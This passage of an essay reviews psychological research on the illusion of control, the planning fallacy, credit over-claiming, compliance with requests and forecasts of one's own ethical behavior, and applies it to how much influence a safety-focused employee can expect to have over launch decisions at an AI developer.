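These data warrant caution because a Harvard investigation concluded that other papers by Gino contained manipulated data. Gino denies manipulating it. On the Many Co-Authors page for *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, where Gino's collaborators describe where their data came from, Moore wrote in April 2024 that Gino had handled all the data files for this paper and that he had never had access to the raw data from any of its three studies. He also reported that a preregistered replication of the second study, with its plan recorded in advance, produced results that largely matched the original.

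The finding does not depend on Gino's data alone. Cobbs gave clinically depressed people and others tasks in which they had varying control over a light, and also found that people overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. Both groups seemed to judge their control by how often the light came on instead of by how much their actions affected it.

In a blog post, *Illusions of Control*, Moore warns against both overestimating and underestimating one's control. He gives the culture of teams and organizations as an example of something people feel too powerless to change. He offers no measurements for that example, but his experiments would predict this mistake in people who have more power than they realize.

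### Managers and the work they supervise

*Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias* (Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues, 1998) looked for a related bias in a setting closer to an office. Participants judged a piece of work after different amounts of supervision. Buell (1997), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that 282 MBA students thought some of them would be managers and others subordinates in designing a wristwatch advertisement. In fact they were all managers, and they all judged the same finished advertisement. The more involved and in control managers felt, the more highly they rated the advertisement, their own managerial ability and their subordinate.

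The advertisement was the same in every case, so the managers had mistaken their own involvement for an improvement. Observers who had taken no part also rated the advertisement higher when they believed a manager had supervised it more closely. A safety lead who spends a month revising a testing plan may therefore overrate the revised plan, and her colleagues may overrate it too because they know how much work she put in. Pfeffer and colleagues found that the bias shrank when they described the participants as team leaders and team members instead of supervisors and subordinates.

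The students judged the quality of a product, not whether they had changed a decision, and real managers often do improve the work. The experiment shows only that feeling responsible for good work is poor evidence of having improved it.

### Control inside an AI developer

A job is more like poker or sports betting than a lottery, because skill affects the result. Clark and Wohl note that people who prefer such games still overestimate their skill, as do stock traders. But the experiments with the mouse and the light suggest that whether an employee overestimates or underestimates her control, and by how much, depends on how much control she has.

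A junior researcher can comment on a launch but can't stop it, so she is more likely to overrate her control over it. A chief executive, or a member of a committee with the power to halt a release, may underrate hers. An executive might believe, for example, that competitors and investors leave her no choice about a launch date that she could move. Her mistake would probably do more harm than the junior researcher's, because she could have delayed the launch.

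Control also varies within a single job. The junior researcher may decide almost everything in a test she designs, and could underrate her effect on it while overrating her effect on the launch. The executive has a great deal of control over her own company and much less over its rivals. She could wrongly think both that her company is unable to pause and that a pause would make its rivals follow.

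The illusion is also likely to be stronger for decisions that often go the way an employee wants anyway. If she objects to launches and the company regularly postpones them, she will see many delays that she could take credit for. The illusion is likely to be weaker for a change in the company's whole course, such as abandoning a model, because if that has never happened, she has no such event to misread.

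All of this is extrapolated from tasks that gave people immediate results many times over, which employees seldom get. An employee's control over an outcome also differs from her influence over the people around her, and *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work* argues that employees at every level tend to underestimate that influence.

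## Forecasting the route from being hired to changing a decision

Someone applying to an AI developer has no influence there yet, so she has to forecast it. She might imagine spending a year earning her colleagues' respect, hearing about a risky launch, and persuading the executive in charge to wait. A story like this can seem complete even when it leaves out a lot.

Such stories encourage the planning fallacy, a mistake named by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. People predict that a project will go faster or better than similar past projects did, even when they know about those projects. They do this because they take the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own case, rather than the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people strongly tend to see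 each problem as unique, and so neglect the record of earlier ones.

Kahneman once made the mistake himself. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and guessed that it would need about two more years. Kahneman asked one member, Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this all along, but it had not affected his own guess. The team took eight more years, and the ministry never used the course.

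### How far plans overrun

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honors theses, which were nearly done. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. They had also predicted how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and averaged 48.6 days.

These averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the full overrun was longer. The gap between the worst-case forecasts and the actual times could be due to chance. Still, fewer than half of the students finished by their worst-case date, and only 30% finished by the date they had called most likely.

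Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). An applicant may therefore be right that they would gain influence sooner than a friend would, but still expect it much too early.

In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked students about ordinary tasks they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. For academic tasks, the students were 74% sure on average that they would meet their predictions, and they met 37% of them. The researchers told some students that their predictions would be compared with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the others, so the others were probably not just trying to look good.

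People predict how many hours they will work on a task more accurately than when they will finish it. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) explain in *Backward planning* that a finishing date also depends on interruptions, competing activities and other delays outside the task. An applicant can probably estimate how long a safety memo will take to write, but when an executive will read the memo may depend on a reorganization or on what a rival company released that week.

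Deadlines helped the students more than they realized. Students with a deadline for an academic task predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, but 81% of them still met the deadline. The thesis writers, who had no outside deadline, overran by the most days. Gaining influence has no deadline of its own either, and someone else sets the launch date, which is the one that matters.

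### Why people set their own past aside

Most of the students could remember being late before. To find out why these memories didn't improve their predictions, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done, and 3% were about what might go wrong. Only 7% were about past experience, mostly past successes.

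The students then explained one time they had finished late and one time a friend had. They gave more temporary and specific causes for their own lateness than for the friend's. Someone who explains her failures this way sees no reason to expect another. An employee whose last three objections failed might blame a launch deadline for the first, a hostile manager for the second and bad timing for the third. Even if she is right about all three, she could still be wrong to expect the fourth to succeed, because it may meet a different obstacle.

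In a fourth study, recalling past experience corrected students' forecasts only when they applied it to the current task. The 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer tutorial. One group predicted unprompted. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar assignments, which was about a day before. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish if the same thing happened again and described how it could. The first two groups finished 1.3 and 1.0 days later than they had predicted. The third group's average prediction was almost exactly right.

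But individual predictions in the third group were no more accurate. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the unprompted group, because some students were now too pessimistic. Their errors canceled out the optimists' errors in the group's average prediction. If the students had assumed they would finish a day before the deadline, as usual, they would have been far too pessimistic. Even a person's own record can be a poor guide when the new task differs from the old ones.

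Other people make the opposite error. In the last study, observers received information about the unprompted students and predicted when they would finish. The observers guessed 8.5 days on average, the students had guessed 5.5, and the true figure was 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record to explain their guess, while only 2% of the students had done so. If an applicant asks a friend how her plan will go, the friend will probably be more pessimistic than she is, and the truth may lie between their two forecasts.

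### Overrated benefits

An applicant who cares about safety mostly wants to know what she will achieve by joining, and delay is only part of that. In *Delusions of Success*, a 2003 article for business executives, Lovallo and Kahneman extended the planning fallacy to cover benefits as well as time. They cite evidence that most large business initiatives, such as mergers and entries into new markets, never pay off. They argue that managers exaggerate the likely benefits and play down the pitfalls, partly because of their own biases and partly because of organizational pressures.

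Competitor neglect is a bias in which planners think about their own strengths and forget that rivals have plans too. An applicant can make the same mistake about her future colleagues. She may imagine how well she will argue for delaying a launch and forget that the product team will be preparing the case for launching on time.

Lovallo and Kahneman also describe how economists would explain the same failures. A company can sensibly back projects that will probably fail, because a few large successes may repay many losses. The same reasoning could apply to joining an AI developer. If someone takes the job because she thinks she has a 3% chance of preventing a disaster, failing wouldn't show that she misjudged her chances. The planning fallacy is a mistake about the odds, so even if most such attempts fail, we can't tell whether the people making them were too hopeful without knowing what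 they expected.

A further explanation is dishonesty. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success: Comment on Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman*, praises their article but argues that it underrates the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) considers both delusion and deception as explanations for projects that finish late and over budget. The figures for railways and stadiums are weak evidence about honest forecasters, because a promoter who gives a realistic price may never get to build.

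The thesis students had no funding to win, so this criticism hardly applies to them, but it may well apply to what recruiters tell applicants. A recruiter with a post to fill has a reason to describe the safety staff as influential, and an applicant who believes him will honestly base her own forecast on his dishonest one. Comparing her forecast with past cases could correct her mistake, but it wouldn't change the recruiter's forecast, because he already knows it is wrong.

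### The steps to a changed decision

Gaining influence can be treated as a project with five steps:

1. The company hires her.
2. She gains enough standing for people to take her seriously.
3. She learns of an important decision while it is still open.
4. Someone with the power to change it hears her case.
5. Her case prevails.

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing them all is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 50% each it is about 3%, and even at 90% each it is about 59%. Someone who already has the job can skip the first step, which raises the chance at 70% per step from 17% to about 24%.

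Most people would overestimate the chance that every step in a plan succeeds. In a 1974 passage reprinted on the blog Farnam Street, Kahneman explains that they start from the chance of a single step and don't lower it enough. An applicant who thinks each step is likely will tend to think the whole plan is likely.

Writing down the steps doesn't always make a forecast less optimistic. Wiese and colleagues report that dividing a task into parts made predictions more realistic in some studies and had no effect in others, and that making a detailed plan can even increase optimism. In their own four experiments, people who planned backward from the goal predicted later finishing times than people who planned forward. An applicant could plan backward by starting with the executive agreeing to a delay and asking what must have happened just before.

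The product is only the chance that one decision changes, and her counterfactual influence is smaller because some decisions would have gone her way without her.

Still, a small chance can be worth taking. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people are often too cautious about risks because they judge each gamble by itself and forget that results even out across many. If a hundred applicants each had a 3% chance of changing an important decision, we would expect about three to succeed. An adviser could sensibly encourage all hundred, provided their ordinary work did little harm, but would still have to tell each applicant that they would probably fail.

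### Whether multiplying the steps misleads

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, thinks calculations like this one mislead people, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

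Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people don't account for what success at early steps would reveal. Suppose there are five steps, and half of all applicants are good at winning people over and have a 90% chance at each one, while the other half have a 50% chance. The average chance per step is 70%, and multiplying that across five steps gives 17%. But 59% of the first group and 3% of the second would complete all five, which is 31% of all applicants. The simple product is too low because most people who reach the later steps belong to the first group, for whom those steps are easier.

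The same example shows why the higher figure shouldn't reassure any particular applicant. Her own chance is 59% or 3%, depending on which group she belongs to, and she may not find out which group that is until she has worked there for some time.

He also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody is willing to give a step more than 80%, anyone can make any outcome look unlikely by adding steps, and a skeptic will be tempted to do so. Critics of joining could easily split "her case prevails" into persuading one executive, surviving an appeal to another, and seeing the promise kept. At 70% each, the two extra steps would lower the estimate from 0.17 to 0.08, even though nobody had learned anything new about the company.

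Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that he had already made each probability depend on the earlier ones, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time. That is one person's recollection, but Yudkowsky offers only a couple of examples himself. His complaints describe ways of multiplying probabilities badly, and an applicant can avoid them by asking at each step, "If I had got this far, how likely would the next step be?"

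### Several routes through one company

Yudkowsky also objects that a chain of steps ignores other ways of reaching the same outcome. An employee who fails to stop a launch at a review meeting might still persuade her manager, or publish a result that changes the company's policy. If she had three independent routes, each with a 0.17 chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (1 − 0.17)³, or about 0.43. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes will work, just as they overestimate the chance of completing every step in a series.

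However, routes inside one company are no more likely to be independent than repeated objections are. All three routes require the company to hire her, all three probably require standing, and they may end at the same executive. The table keeps every step at 70% and shows what happens as the routes share more steps.

| What the three routes have in common | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
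| Nothing | 0.42 |
| Being hired and gaining standing | 0.35 |
| Being hired, gaining standing, and whether the executive can be persuaded | 0.30 |
| Every step | 0.17 |

The extra routes still help in the middle two rows, because they give her more chances to learn of the decision and be heard. They can't help her if the company never hires her or the executive won't listen to anyone.

Optimists can also misuse this calculation. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternatives can make an outcome look probable, much as a long list of steps can make it look improbable. If an applicant had ten independent routes, each with a 17% chance of working, she would have an 84% chance that at least one worked. If she thought of most of them while trying to justify the job to herself, she should ask how many a single refusal from the chief executive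 would block.

### What a year of waiting costs

Each step takes time, and AI systems improve in the meantime. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year.

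An employee who spends a year gaining standing will therefore be arguing about very different models from the ones she was hired to worry about. If she overran her plan by as much as the thesis students did, her 12 months would become nearly 20, and the growth over that time would be about 44-fold. Nobody has measured such overruns for influence at work, so the 44-fold figure only illustrates how much growth a delay can add.

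In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of more than two.

A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's had also grown more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Models do lag on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's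 staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A researcher who designs tests for dangerous behavior may therefore stay useful for longer than one who mainly writes code.

Even so, she may not have long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Someone hired in early 2027 might gain her standing just as the company stopped needing people like her, and it would then have less reason to listen to her. But such forecasts can change quickly. The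 most bullish member of the group had previously given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

Fast progress could also make it more valuable to have the executives' trust early. If the most dangerous decisions come once the models are much stronger, an employee who already has that trust will be better placed than someone who joins then. If the decisions come while she is still earning it, the year she spends doing so is wasted. Some people can avoid the wait, as Christiano did by going straight onto OpenAI's board and the committee that can halt a release. A junior researcher usually can't, so her forecast should include a date by which she expects to be heard and a guess at which decisions the company will already have made.

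## Judging one's influence after joining

A year into the job, an employee can compare her forecast with what happened. She knows which launches the company delayed and which rules it rewrote, but not what it would have done without her. Comparing the launches she opposed with those she let pass could overstate her influence, because she opposes the ones that look dangerous, and the company may be more likely to delay those anyway.

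An employee who can't tell what would have happened without her can underestimate her influence as well as overestimate it. For example, an executive who expects her to object may drop a risky plan before she hears of it. But she remembers what she said and did much better than what others contributed, so she may give herself too much of the credit.

### Shares that add up to more than the whole

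In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples who did what at home. For each of 20 activities, such as making breakfast, husband and wife separately marked a line running from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband". On 16 of the 20, the spouses' claimed shares added up to more than 100% on average. Spouses even over-claimed responsibility for causing arguments, so vanity can't be the full explanation. Ross and Sicoly attributed much of the over-claiming to memory, since spouses could give more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's.

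Members of larger groups over-claim more, because each has more of other people's work to overlook. *Many hands make overlooked work* (Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, 2016) reports this effect among academic co-authors, among MBA students in study groups, and in two experiments that varied group size. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*, members' claims added up to more than 140% in some teams of eight or more. At a total of 140%, the average member of a team of eight claims 17.5% of the work, when the average share is 12.5%.

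Suppose ten employees write a policy on testing models before release, and each believes she supplied a fifth of it. Their claims add up to 200%, so the average claim is twice as large as it should be. As many as five could be right, but only if the other five contributed nothing. An employee who knows only that all ten made the same claim should lower her estimate to 10%.

Her counterfactual influence may be smaller than even her 10% share of the credit. If her replacement and the other nine would have done three-quarters of her part without her, she changed 2.5% of the policy, an eighth of what she claimed.

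Counterfactual influence can also be larger than a share of the credit. Suppose the same ten people vote on the policy, which needs six votes to pass. If it passes six to four, each of the six made the whole difference, because the policy would have failed without that person's vote. If it passes eight to two, no single person's vote made a difference. Claims about counterfactual influence therefore don't have to add up to 100%, and a total of 200% doesn't prove that anyone is mistaken. The experiments show that people are bad at dividing credit, which matters here because an employee who wants to know her influence is likely to start from her share of the work.

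Over-claiming is fairly easy to reduce in a small team. Chicago Booth Review reports that students in Schroeder and colleagues' research claimed less when they first estimated how much the others had done, or just listed their teammates' names. Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023), in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, gave groups real tasks and found systematic over-claiming, which shrank when teammates could discuss who had done what before making their claims. Credit for a launch at an AI developer is harder to divide this way. Hundreds of people may have worked on it, and an employee who argued for a delay may not know that the legal department, a chip supplier and two other teams were also asking for one.

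### Successes and failures

People also tend to attribute good events to something lasting and general about themselves, and bad events to outside or passing causes. In *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (2004), Amy Mezulis, Lyn Abramson and colleagues pooled 266 studies of this self-serving bias. The average difference between how people explained good and bad events was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large. It was 1.05 in American samples, 0.70 in other Western ones and 0.30 in Asian ones.

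Such a difference isn't always a mistake, because people mostly attempt things they are good at, and their successes may reflect their abilities more than their failures do. But it can badly distort the record from which an employee judges her influence. Suppose she raises 12 objections and the company acts on three. She remembers all nine failures but leaves six out of her count because she explains them away, as the students did with their late projects. She then counts three successes out of six, or 50%, when the true figure is 25%. If the company would have made one of the three changes anyway, she affected only two cases in 12, or about 17%.

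When someone's work has done harm, the two biases have opposite effects. The spouses in Ross and Sicoly's study overestimated their own part in causing arguments as well as in making breakfast, so an engineer might take too much of the blame for a dangerous feature she helped to build. The self-serving bias would lead her to take too little, perhaps by reasoning that management had decided on the feature before she joined the project. Taking too little blame is the more worrying error for someone who believes the company is safer with her there, because she has to weigh the harm her ordinary work does against the good she does.

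### Being consulted

Companies often ask staff for their views, and employees can easily conclude that their answers affected the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested how people react to being consulted. An experimenter set students a goal for how much work to do. Some students could give their opinion before he set the goal. Others could give it only after he had told them the goal, when it was too late to change it. A third group had no say.

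The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control explained only some of the difference in how fair they thought it was. People seem to value being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it shows that someone respects them.

Lind and colleagues measured fairness, and a person can think a process fair while knowing that she didn't affect the result. The mistake is to treat the feeling of having had a fair hearing as evidence of influence. If an AI developer circulates a launch plan for comment after its executives have settled the date, a safety researcher may get a long meeting, a sympathetic audience and a note of thanks without having any influence. She would learn more from finding out whether the executives could still have changed the date when they asked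 for her comments, and whether they had ever changed one after such a meeting.

Consultation isn't necessarily a sham, however. An executive who has already decided on one launch may remember her argument when planning the next.

### How readily people say yes

The evidence so far suggests that experience will lead an employee to overestimate her influence. But when people ask others directly for something, they tend to underestimate their influence.

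In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) sent participants to ask strangers for favors. According to Rigoglioso (2008), writing for Stanford's business school, the participants asked to borrow phones, handed out questionnaires, and asked students to walk them at least two blocks towards the campus gym. Beforehand, each participant estimated how many people they would have to ask, and they overestimated the number by about 50%. Volunteers raising money for the Leukemia and Lymphoma Society also overestimated how many people they would have to ask, and underestimated the average donation by $17.

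Vanessa Bohns, who published the first study under the name Lake, later repeated it with many other requests. In *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016), she reports that participants made requests of more than 14,000 strangers and underestimated compliance by 48% on average. People in both the United States and China made this error, but it was smaller in China.

People also comply with requests they dislike. In one experiment, participants asked strangers to vandalize a library book. Many protested, but the strangers agreed more often than the participants expected. An employee's influence over her colleagues can therefore do harm without her noticing, for example if she asks a hesitant engineer to skip a check so the team can finish on time.

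Bohns' later work with Mahdi Roghanizad, *Ask in Person* (2016), found an important limit. In the first study, 45 students each asked ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face or by email. In the second, 60 students asked people who had agreed to complete a paid questionnaire to correct the grammar in a document without pay, a more tedious task.

| Request | Expected to agree | Agreed |
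|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, in person | 5.1 of 10 | 7.2 of 10 |
| Questionnaire, by email | 5.5 of 10 | 0.2 of 10 |
| Unpaid editing, in person | 4.4 of 7 | 5.4 of 7 |
| Unpaid editing, by email | 4.1 of 7 | 2.4 of 7 |

In both studies, the students expected nearly the same success by email as in person. They underestimated how often people would agree in person and overestimated how often they would agree by email, by a huge margin for the questionnaire. In the second study, students in the face-to-face group had to approach every sixth stranger, so they couldn't have succeeded by picking out friendly faces. The email result in that study is less reliable, because only 44 of the 210 people contacted completed the paid questionnaire, and the researchers drew repeated samples from those 44. According to Roghanizad and Bohns, the gap arose because the students knew they were trustworthy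 and forgot that an email from a stranger looks suspicious.

People trust a colleague's email more than a stranger's, so the difference between asking by email and asking in person is probably smaller inside a company. But much of the debate about safety at a large company takes place in documents and messages, often between people who have never met. Experiments in which people asked face to face therefore offer little reassurance to a researcher who sends an executive a memo.

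### Why people say yes

Researchers disagree about why people underestimate compliance. Bohns argues that people don't realize how awkward it is for others to refuse them. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, argue that people underestimate how much others want to help. In six experiments with 2,118 people, those who needed help consistently expected others to be less willing than the helpers said they were. In the first, visitors to a park imagined either asking to borrow a stranger's phone or being asked for theirs. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who imagined asking rated the stranger's willingness at 5.2 on average, while those who imagined being asked rated their own at 6.7.

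Zhao and Epley also cast some doubt on the size of the original effect. When they asked what percentage of people would agree to lend a phone, those asking estimated 50% and those asked estimated 47%. Across eight such comparisons, the difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. But these comparisons used imagined or remembered requests, so they don't contradict the field studies, in which researchers counted how many people actually agreed.

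The evidence for awkwardness is weak. In the second email study, students asking in person slightly overestimated how uncomfortable people would feel about refusing (they predicted 3.6, and people reported 3.4).

Why people agree to requests matters to an employee who wants to change a decision. If they agree because refusing is awkward, her advantage will shrink with an executive who refuses requests every day and can do it politely. If they agree because they want to help, her advantage will depend on whether the executive thinks delaying a launch would help. He may think launching on time helps customers, investors or the country.

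Bohns and Francis Flynn also mention a simpler explanation in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work*. People may underrate their influence over others because they have so much of it, as they did with their control in the laboratory tasks. Zhao and Epley cite an observational study in eight cultures in which people fulfilled 88% of everyday requests. If this explanation is right, employees will overrate their chances of getting a delay when executives grant only one in twenty such requests.

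### Influence an employee doesn't notice

Someone can shape a colleague's opinion and then treat it as independent support for her own. Bohns and Flynn describe a 1986 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and Edward Jones in which participants asked a person political questions and pressed a button to tell him whether to read out the prepared liberal answer or the conservative one. Those who made him give more liberal answers still rated him as more liberal. A safety lead who asks her team leading questions may similarly underestimate her influence over the team and overestimate how many people reached her view on their own.

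Formal power may lead people to overestimate their influence. In a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, participants supervised one worker more closely than another and heard that both had done equally well. They trusted the closely supervised worker less, apparently thinking he had worked only because he was watched. An employee who audits a product team every week may likewise conclude that her audits make the team behave well, and she will never see how it behaves without them.

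Bohns and Flynn infer from studies like this that people who use rewards and punishments overrate their influence, while people who rely on persuasion underrate it. They suggest this is why some chief executives believe they can control anyone. The laboratory control tasks suggest the opposite for powerful people. But Strickland's supervisors had only a few fines and bonuses to hand out, and the people in the control tasks had no one to supervise. Neither result is enough to predict how a member of a committee that can halt a release will judge her importance.

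Employees who argue for safety are often in a minority, and minorities can shift opinion in ways that are hard to see. In 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed 36 blue slides to groups of six people. In some groups, two members were working for the experimenters. When these two called every slide green, the other four called slides green 8.4% of the time, compared with about 0.25% in groups without such a pair. When the two called only two-thirds of the slides green, the figure fell to about 1.25%. Moscovici concluded that a minority persuades mainly by being consistent.

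In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues pooled 97 studies of how people who hold a minority opinion influence others. The influence was clearest when others answered in private, on questions only indirectly related to the one the minority had argued about, and weaker when they had to answer publicly. So a researcher who keeps warning about one kind of test failure might make a colleague more careful about another kind without ever learning of it, while also seeing him approve the launch she opposed.

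These experiments are only mildly encouraging. Two people in six is a third of the group, far more than the safety staff's share of most companies. Nobody in the majority stood to lose money or a promotion by calling a slide green, yet more than 90% of their answers stayed the same.

### Asking a colleague and opposing a launch

An employee who asks the engineer at the next desk to run one more test is in much the same position as Flynn and Lake's participants, because she is asking directly and in person for a small favor. She will probably underestimate her chances of getting a yes. The best evidence for this comes from counting how people answered real requests. The main doubt is whether results from strangers apply to colleagues, who will have to deal with her again and may already owe her a favor.

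Opposing a launch differs in almost every respect. The executive may have weeks to consider his answer and colleagues to help him refuse. Saying yes could cost the company a lot of money. Bohns and Flynn expect people to overestimate their influence, rather than underestimate it, when several pressures act on the same person, because each pressure then has little effect. An executive deciding on a launch hears from the sales team, the board and the press about rival models, as well as from the safety staff. Rigoglioso quotes Flynn's advice to worry more about how one asks than about how much one asks for, but this came from comparing a one-page questionnaire with a ten-page one. We can't infer much from it about a request to postpone a product.

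Many attempts to change a decision involve both kinds of request. Suppose an employee needs a colleague to run a test, and then needs an executive to delay the launch because of the result. She thinks the colleague has a 40% chance of agreeing and the executive a 30% chance, so she gives the whole plan a 12% chance of working. If the true figures are 60% and 5%, the plan has a 3% chance. She has overestimated her influence on the launch by a factor of four, even though she underestimated the chance that her colleague would agree.

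Her mistake about the colleague also matters, because it could stop her from asking. Bohns and Flynn add that employees who doubt their influence may report wrongdoing to outsiders without trying their managers first. People also tend to ask too indirectly. In Flynn and Lake's experiments, those who needed help wrongly expected a meaningful look to work better than a direct question, and a flyer to get more questionnaires filled in than asking outright. An employee who leaves a worried comment in a shared document and hopes someone will act on it may be making the same mistake.

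Flynn told Rigoglioso that people overestimate how likely others are to come to them for help, so an open-door policy does little unless the manager actively encourages people to use it. If a safety lead hears no complaints before a launch, she may think her staff would have come to her if they were worried. But they may have kept quiet because they assumed she couldn't do anything about it.

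## Predicting that one will object or resign

Plans to make an AI developer safer from within usually depend on a person's prediction that she will object when it matters and leave if objecting achieves nothing. 80,000 Hours, for example, suggests that an employee who sees something really harmful could organize internal complaints, blow the whistle or resign. But some staff who expected to speak up when they took the job keep quiet before a launch. People often overestimate how readily they will do the right thing when they have something to lose, and being in a job can keep giving them reasons to put it off.

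### Forecasting one's own good deeds

In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared what students predicted about their own good deeds with what students then did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, later summarized three of the results:

| Behavior | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
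| Cooperating with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students overestimated themselves by 23 to 40 percentage points and other people by only 3 to 13. They understood people in general fairly well but did not apply that understanding to themselves.

Students also overestimated how generous they would be with money. According to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), they predicted that they would give about half of a $5 fee to charity and that others would give about $1.80. Students who actually had the choice gave $1.53 on average, though the totals in the release imply that only 13 students gave real money, so this figure is imprecise. In another experiment, students could take a tedious task or an easier one, leaving the other task to either another student or a 10-year-old girl. Many predicted that they would take the tedious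 task, especially to spare the girl. Most of those who actually had to choose took the easier one, and they were as willing to leave the tedious task to the girl as to another student.

People seem to make this exception because they think circumstances sway others more than themselves. Emily Balcetis and Dunning described to students an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. The students said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other students to help when alone and 50% in a group. In the actual experiment, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students had overestimated how many others would help, but they were right that far fewer would do so in a group. An employee who imagines objecting to a launch may picture only herself and the executive, and forget the eight silent colleagues around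 the table.

Those colleagues may be worried too. Dunning notes that many students have private doubts about heavy drinking, don't realize that others share them, and go along with the crowd. Several worried people in a launch review could likewise each mistake the others' silence for approval.

People also misremember their past lapses, so memory may not correct these forecasts. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* reports five experiments in which people divided money with strangers and later recalled how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even though they earned more for accurate answers. The error occurred mainly among people who had given less than they themselves thought fair. An employee who let a risky launch pass last year may likewise remember arguing against it harder than she did.

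People in some cultures make smaller errors when predicting their own behavior. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found that people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In one of their studies, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give away. A week later, children from countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted, while those from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted.

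### Refusing an unethical request

An employee who opposes a launch has to defy someone with authority over her, whereas nobody had told the students at Cornell to keep their money. In 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment closer to her situation. A researcher told Dutch students about a sensory deprivation experiment that had caused panic and hallucinations. He asked each of them to write an enthusiastic message recruiting fellow students for a similar experiment, without mentioning the dangers. The student could comply, refuse, or report him by putting a form in a mailbox for the ethics committee.

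Of the 149 students, 77% obeyed, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the researchers asked 138 other people what they would do, only 4% thought they would obey. If the two groups were alike, at least 73% of people would have been wrong about what they would do.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo later repeated the experiment with 600 students in Palermo, this time counting only refusals. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017) reports the results for six groups of 100:

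| Situation | Refused |
|---|---|
| Reading about the request and predicting one's own response | 86% |
| Receiving the request alone | 21% |
| Sitting with two students who refused | 76% |
| Also being asked to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Having just refused a different unethical request | 42% |
| Hearing that the previous student had refused | 26% |

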